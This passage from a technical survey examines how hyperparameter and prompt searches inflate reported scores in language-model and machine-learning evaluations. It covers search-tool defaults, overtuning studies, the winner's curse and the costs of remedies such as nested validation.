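They tested four models of 27 to 49 billion parameters. For AIME and Count Down 4, puzzles where the goal is to make a target number from four given ones, they searched three temperatures, four values of top-p and six of $\beta$, and reported each method's best combination. They tried 72 combinations for the new method and 12 for ordinary sampling. The paper describes no separate validation problems, so the reported scores appear to come from the same problems used to choose the settings.

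The experiments on GPQA-Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and LiveCodeBench used one shared setting for every model, with $\beta = 1$. A stricter test in an appendix used one setting for each model and method, chosen by its average on AIME and Count Down 4, and applied it to the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | How they chose the settings | Average gain over four models (points) |
|---|---|---|
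| AIME 2022–2024 | Best on the same problems | 1.4 |
| Count Down 4 | Best on the same problems | 3.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | One shared setting | 1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | One shared setting | 0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Tuned on AIME and Count Down 4 | 1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Tuned on AIME and Count Down 4 | 0.8 |

The larger search could explain most of the AIME gain. We estimated earlier that one pass through 90 AIME problems has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the average of five passes has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. If all settings were equally good, the best of 72 would beat the best of 12 by about a point on average. Some settings were surely worse than others, so the larger search probably added less than that.

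The last two rows are the most convincing, because Zhuang and colleagues picked those settings on other benchmarks. All eight gains behind these rows are positive, from 0.6 to 3.3 points. If the method had no effect, the chance of eight gains out of eight would be 1 in 256, or somewhat higher because the same models appear twice. The gain is likely real, but it averages only about 1.2 points.

For their best-of-N curves, they drew $N$ random values of each of the three settings, holding the other two at their defaults, and recorded how far the best draw beat the first. With $N = 15$, the improvement was nearly 7.5% for $\beta$ and 6% to 6.5% for temperature and top-p. They concluded that $\beta$ matters most. But a setting also shows a large improvement if some of its values are very bad, because the first draw will sometimes be one of those. The grid also had six values of $\beta$, four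 of top-p and three of temperature, so 15 draws must have included repeats, and $\beta$ had twice as many chances of a lucky score as temperature. The curves don't compare the new method with well-tuned ordinary sampling.

### What the curves leave out

A curve includes only the trials in the paper, but tuning starts earlier. Nguyen and colleagues took min-p's usual values of 0.05 and 0.1 from open-source users, who had already found they worked. Top-p's usual values of 0.9 and 0.95 have a similar history. A new method, like the highway network, has probably also had extra tuning during its development, and $n$ includes none of that tuning.

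The estimate also assumes random search, in which trials are independent, so you can't put scores from a tool such as Vizier directly into the formula.

The width of the search range can change the result just as much. In the min-p example, a user who tries one of the five temperatures at random gets 5.2 points more from min-p than from top-p. If the range stops at a temperature of 1, the advantage is only 1.1 points. Adding temperatures that nobody would use makes the more tolerant method look better at small budgets.

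The range of settings searched can also be too narrow to include a competing method's best value. Schaeffer makes this criticism of the paper on p-less sampling, a rule with no setting to tune, which ICLR selected for a talk in 2026. The paper's main results compare p-less sampling with other rules at their default settings. In a wider search for one model, top-p at 0.4 scored 0.264 on GSM8K and p-less sampling scored 0.267, on a measure that combines accuracy over temperatures from 0.5 to 2. A rule that needs no tuning can still be useful, since many users never tune, but it then has to outperform the other rules at $n = 1$, with defaults that suit the task.

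Equal numbers of trials can also take very different amounts of time. Nguyen and colleagues report that min-p, top-p and top-k generally took two to five minutes per evaluation of Mistral 7B, while two older truncation rules, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ sampling, took two hours each on GSM8K. A team could try at least 24 settings of min-p in the time it takes to try one setting of $\eta$ sampling.

*Show Your Work* handles this by plotting expected scores against computing time. On another sentiment task, simple word vectors gave the best expected score with less than two hours of computing. Vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model, did best with six hours to a day when ELMo's weights were fixed. Fine-tuning ELMo was worthwhile only with much more computing time, such as ten days.

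## Search tools: how a winning trial is picked and how far its score can be trusted

The best-of-n curves assume that a team draws settings at random, trains every trial to the end and keeps the best score. But search tools often stop weak trials early and reduce each trial's checkpoints to one score by rules that most users never set.

### How a tool spends its trials

Random search draws each trial's settings independently from ranges the user gives, while grid search tries every combination of a few fixed values. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that random search can be far more efficient when the score depends mostly on a few hyperparameters. Suppose a team has 25 trials for tuning learning rate and dropout, and only the learning rate matters. A five-by-five grid tests five learning rates five times each, while random search tests 25 different ones.

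Training every trial to the end wastes time on clearly bad settings. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes methods such as successive halving and Hyperband, which end weak trials early and give the saved time to promising ones. For example, a team could train 81 trials for one epoch each, then continue the best 27 to epoch 3, the best 9 to epoch 9, the best 3 to epoch 27 and the best one to epoch 81. This takes 297 epochs, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 trials to the end.

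Cutting trials early relies on early scores predicting late ones. In the pretraining runs of Kim and colleagues, models with strong weight decay improved slowly for most of the run but finished ahead, so an early cut could have removed them. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several rounds of halving, some with many short trials and some with a few long ones. The choice of score also matters, but Guan, Zhang and colleagues point out in *A Systematic Study on Early Stopping Metrics in HPO* that researchers know little about how it affects the reliability of the cuts.

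### The defaults that decide a result

The `scope` setting controls how Ray Tune picks the best trial once the trials are done. According to Ray's documentation, the default is `last`, which compares trials by their final step. The alternatives are the average over all steps, the average over the last five or ten, and `all`, which uses each trial's best step.

These rules can pick different winners from the same search. Trial A below uses example scores that the user ejschwartz gave in the Hugging Face forum thread *Hyperparameter optimization and load_best_model_at_end*. Trials B and C are invented.

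| Trial | Validation accuracy after epochs 1–4 (%) | Last | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 80, 90, 85 | 85 | 76.3 | **90** |
| B | 60, 82, 86, 87 | **87** | 78.8 | 87 |
| C | 78, 84, 85, 84 | 84 | **82.8** | 85 |

Ray's default would return B. The average over all steps favors C because it learned quickly, which says little about the finished model.

Hugging Face's widely used training program, the *Trainer*, has separate settings for choosing a checkpoint and for choosing a trial. According to its documentation, by default it does not evaluate the model during training and finishes with the final weights. If the user turns on evaluation and `load_best_model_at_end`, it loads the "best" checkpoint instead, which is the one with the lowest validation loss unless the user names another metric. In the 75 runs of Chang and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint by lowest validation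 loss scored 0.76 points below using the final one.

Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a related option that saves disk space by keeping only the best checkpoint. A team that uses it can no longer check whether the final checkpoint would have done better.

The Trainer's search function uses Optuna or Ray Tune, and Optuna if both are installed. Optuna ranks trials by the one number that the program returns for each. The Trainer's default number is the validation loss if the user has defined no metrics, and the sum of all the metrics otherwise. Adding BLEU, which runs to 100, to exact-match accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 gives a number that is almost entirely BLEU. The default direction is also to minimize, so a user who adds BLEU and forgets to change the direction will get the settings with the worst translations. (The documentation's text gives the default number of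 trials as 100, but the function's signature sets it to 20.)

The score a search uses for a trial can also differ from the score of the checkpoint that was kept. The forum user had turned on `load_best_model_at_end`, but the search, run through the tracking service Weights & Biases, still received each trial's most recent score. For trial A, it would have used 85, although the Trainer kept the checkpoint that scored 90.

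### Three places where luck enters

Suppose a search runs 20 trials whose settings are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%. Chance differences in the weights make runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each trial has ten equally good late checkpoints, but their validation scores vary with a standard deviation of another point because of chance in the validation questions. If all these chance effects are independent, the winner's expected scores are as follows.

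| How the tool scores a trial | Winner on the validation set | Same model on a test set | New run with the same settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 72.6 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| Average of the ten | 72.0 | 71.8 | 70.0 |
| Best of the ten | 73.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |

Selecting a checkpoint within each trial adds about 1.5 points to every trial's score before the search compares trials. Selecting a trial adds the remaining 2.2 points of inflation. A score on a test set still includes 1.6 points that come from luck in the weights. Real checkpoints are correlated, so selecting among them usually adds less than 1.5 points. Averaging late checkpoints gives the least inflated score and also finds the best model, because it reduces noise in the comparison between trials.

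By default, the Trainer gives every trial the same training seed, 42, but luck still affects the trained weights because changing the learning rate alters the course of training much as a new seed would. A setting that usually fails can therefore win because its single trial went well. Ray's default filter also drops trials whose score is not a valid number, so the winner's report does not include any similar settings that crashed.

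Some teams openly select seeds. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, note that the developers of Google's BERT language model trained several random restarts on small tasks and kept the one that did best on development data. The chosen score then reflects the luckiest restart rather than the method's typical performance.

### Overfitting the validation set

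Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argued that a search can overfit its validation data just as training overfits training data. If the validation score is too low by the same amount for every setting, the ranking of settings doesn't change. Random errors do change the ranking, and the search favors settings whose errors raised their scores. A noisy validation score can therefore be a poor guide even if it is right on average.

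They found that this effect was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms. Their clearest examples came from synthetic data, where validation scores kept improving while test scores got worse. Their evidence from real data was weaker.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in practice. They looked at each search's leaders, the settings that had the best validation score at some point. If $\lambda^*_t$ is the leader after $t$ trials and $\text{test}(\cdot)$ is the error on unseen data, overtuning is

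$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

If the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%, overtuning is 1 point. Dividing this by the largest improvement along the way, 5 points, gives a relative overtuning of 0.2. A value above 1 means the final leader is worse than the first setting.

They calculated overtuning for seven published collections of searches, all of which used random search or fixed grids. About 60% of searches had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and about 10% had more than 1. These shares leave out the 38.5% of all searches that barely improved on the first setting, because dividing by such a small improvement gives meaningless values. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two others had some in over half of their searches and severe cases in more than 15%.

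A more sophisticated search method may overfit the validation data more. Schneider and colleagues cite a comparison on 64 datasets in which Bayesian optimization, the kind of search Vizier uses, produced more inflated validation scores than random search, though it still found slightly better settings.

Other studies found little harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions, where participants scored many attempts on the same held-out data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), every search method scored somewhat better on validation data than on test data, but using the validation results instead of the test results would not have changed the main conclusions.

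Fregonara and colleagues tuned directly on the test set. They trained eight models on each of two image tasks and three language-classification tasks, for 36,000 training runs in total. In each of 30 repetitions, they drew new data splits and 30 random settings, including the seed, then compared the setting that scored best on the validation set with the one that scored best on the test set.

Tuning on the test set raised scores on every task, as it was bound to, since the best test score among 30 trials can't be lower than any of the others. But the gain was often small compared with other noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed when the team tuned all of them on the test set.

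This supports the claim that equal bias on both sides does little harm to a comparison. It doesn't justify comparisons in which a team tunes only its own method this way, which Fregonara and colleagues call unfair.

Validation sets in text generation are often much smaller than those in these studies, and smaller sets are noisier. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 86%, but the best of them is expected to score 91.2% on a test set of 200 items. Most measurements of overtuning also concern classifiers. Agbaria (2026), in *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, studies overtuning in fine-tuned language models, but on a binary classification task.

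### The winner's curse in prompt tuning

Search can inflate scores without any training. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned only the prompts of eleven open models, meaning the instructions and worked examples given before each question. They used the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. For each model and subject, they ran random search and DSPy, a prompt-optimization toolkit, each with four budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens, which gives 176 cases.

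In each case the tuner left a shortlist of prompts. Zhang and colleagues scored the shortlist on questions the tuner had not used and asked whether the tuned system beat the default prompt. They compared four rules for reporting the tuned score:

- **Best score** scores every prompt on all the questions and reports the highest result.
- **One split** picks the best prompt on some of the questions and reports its score on the rest.
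- **Repeated splits** does the same for several random splits and averages the results.
- **SIREN**, their proposed correction, also uses repeated splits, but it weights all the prompts instead of picking one.

SIREN gives prompt $k$, with accuracy $s_k$ on the scoring half of a split, the weight

$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_\ell e^{s_\ell/\tau}}$$

It then takes the weighted average of the prompts' accuracies on the other half and averages this over ten splits. To get a confidence interval, it randomly reweights each question's contribution 2,000 times, which takes far less computing than rerunning the tuner.

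The table shows how often each rule correctly judged the tuned settings against the default. A tie with the default counts as wrong. The first results column sums the counts that Zhang and colleagues report for the two subjects and two tuners, with every rule judged by SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts. In the second, each rule is judged by the system it describes.

| Reporting rule | Right verdicts, common reference (of 176) | Right verdicts, own target (of 176) | Average error, own target (points) |
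|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 109 | 165 | 0.22 |
| One split | 121 | 126 | 1.28 |
| Repeated splits | 135 | 148 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 167 | 165 | 0.24 |

Judged against the common reference, reporting the best score gives the wrong verdict in 38% of cases and SIREN does in 5%. But in the main experiments that reference, which SIREN estimates, was roughly the average accuracy of the shortlisted prompts, whereas most teams would deploy the best one. The prompts' weights were nearly equal because $\tau$ was 1 and the accuracies lay between 0 and 1. For example, prompts with accuracies of 40% and 30% would get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%.

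With Yi-1.5 on math questions, using DSPy and a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the default prompt scored 19.6%, the best tuned prompt 21.4% and the mixture 19.3%. Tuning helped under the best-score rule but not under SIREN. Both conclusions can be right, because the first is about the best tuned prompt and the second is about the mixture.

When each rule is judged by its own target, best score and SIREN tie at 165. This does not show that the best-score rule's scores can be trusted, because the check treats the observed questions as the full population. If a prompt happened to suit those questions, that luck raises both the reported score and the target, so the 0.22 points probably understates the real inflation.

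A simulation with known true scores avoids this problem. With 50 equally good prompts and 500 questions, the winner's curse made the best score 4.3 points too high on average, and intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 49% of the time. SIREN corrects this, with intervals that contain the true value about 95% of the time, but mostly by estimating the score of a different system.

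The choice of system also affects quality. In a smaller experiment on law questions, Zhang and colleagues reran the tuner ten times. On fresh questions, the prompts it returned averaged 35.2% and the mixtures 34.4%. A team that plans to deploy one prompt would do better to choose it first and then score it on questions not used to choose it.

### What the remedies cost

For a search with 20 trials on a new method, the main remedies differ greatly in the training they require.

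| Remedy | Extra training runs | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Test set used once | 0 | Luck with the validation questions |
| Winner retrained with five new seeds, scored on the test set | 5 | Also luck in the weights |
| Nested validation with five parts | 100 | Both, for the whole search procedure |
| Same search for the baseline | 20 | An unequal number of attempts |

Using a test set once requires no extra training, but it uses up labelled data. At 86% accuracy, the margin of error is about ±4.8 points with 200 questions, and narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 4,600. *Model validation in machine learning* points out that a team needs a new test set as soon as the old one's scores have influenced the model.

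Retraining the winning configuration, as Akhtar and colleagues did, is the only low-compute way to find out how much of its score came from lucky weights. With five runs, the standard error of the mean score is still 0.45 times the standard deviation between runs.

Nested validation repeats the whole search several times. The team divides its data into, say, five parts and sets one aside. It runs the search on the other four, splitting them again into training and validation data, and scores the winner on the part it set aside. Then it does the same for each of the other parts. *Exploiting random projections and sparsity with random forests and gradient boosting methods* (2017), a thesis, explains that the second split is needed because the score is biased if the same data are used both to choose the setting and to score it.

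Zhang and colleagues ran nested validation for one model on the law questions. They split the data into five parts and used four tuner seeds, which took 20 complete searches. The result was 32.4%, close to SIREN's average of 32.7% over the same searches. This is practical when tuning prompts, but few teams could fine-tune a large model 100 times to check one score. Nested validation works best with small datasets and small models, and it fails if the team redesigns its method after seeing the results.

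A search can also draw a new split of training and validation data for each trial, so that no setting can win by suiting one particular validation set. This takes no extra training runs, and Schneider and colleagues cite two studies where it improved the settings that the search found.

Giving the baseline the same search makes the comparison fairer, but it cancels the bias only if both methods are equally noisy. Suppose each method has 20 trials, all equally good apart from noise, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1 point for the new method and 0.4 for the baseline. On average, luck then adds 1.9 points to the new method's best score and 0.75 to the baseline's. The new method would appear to win by more than a point only because its scores are noisier.
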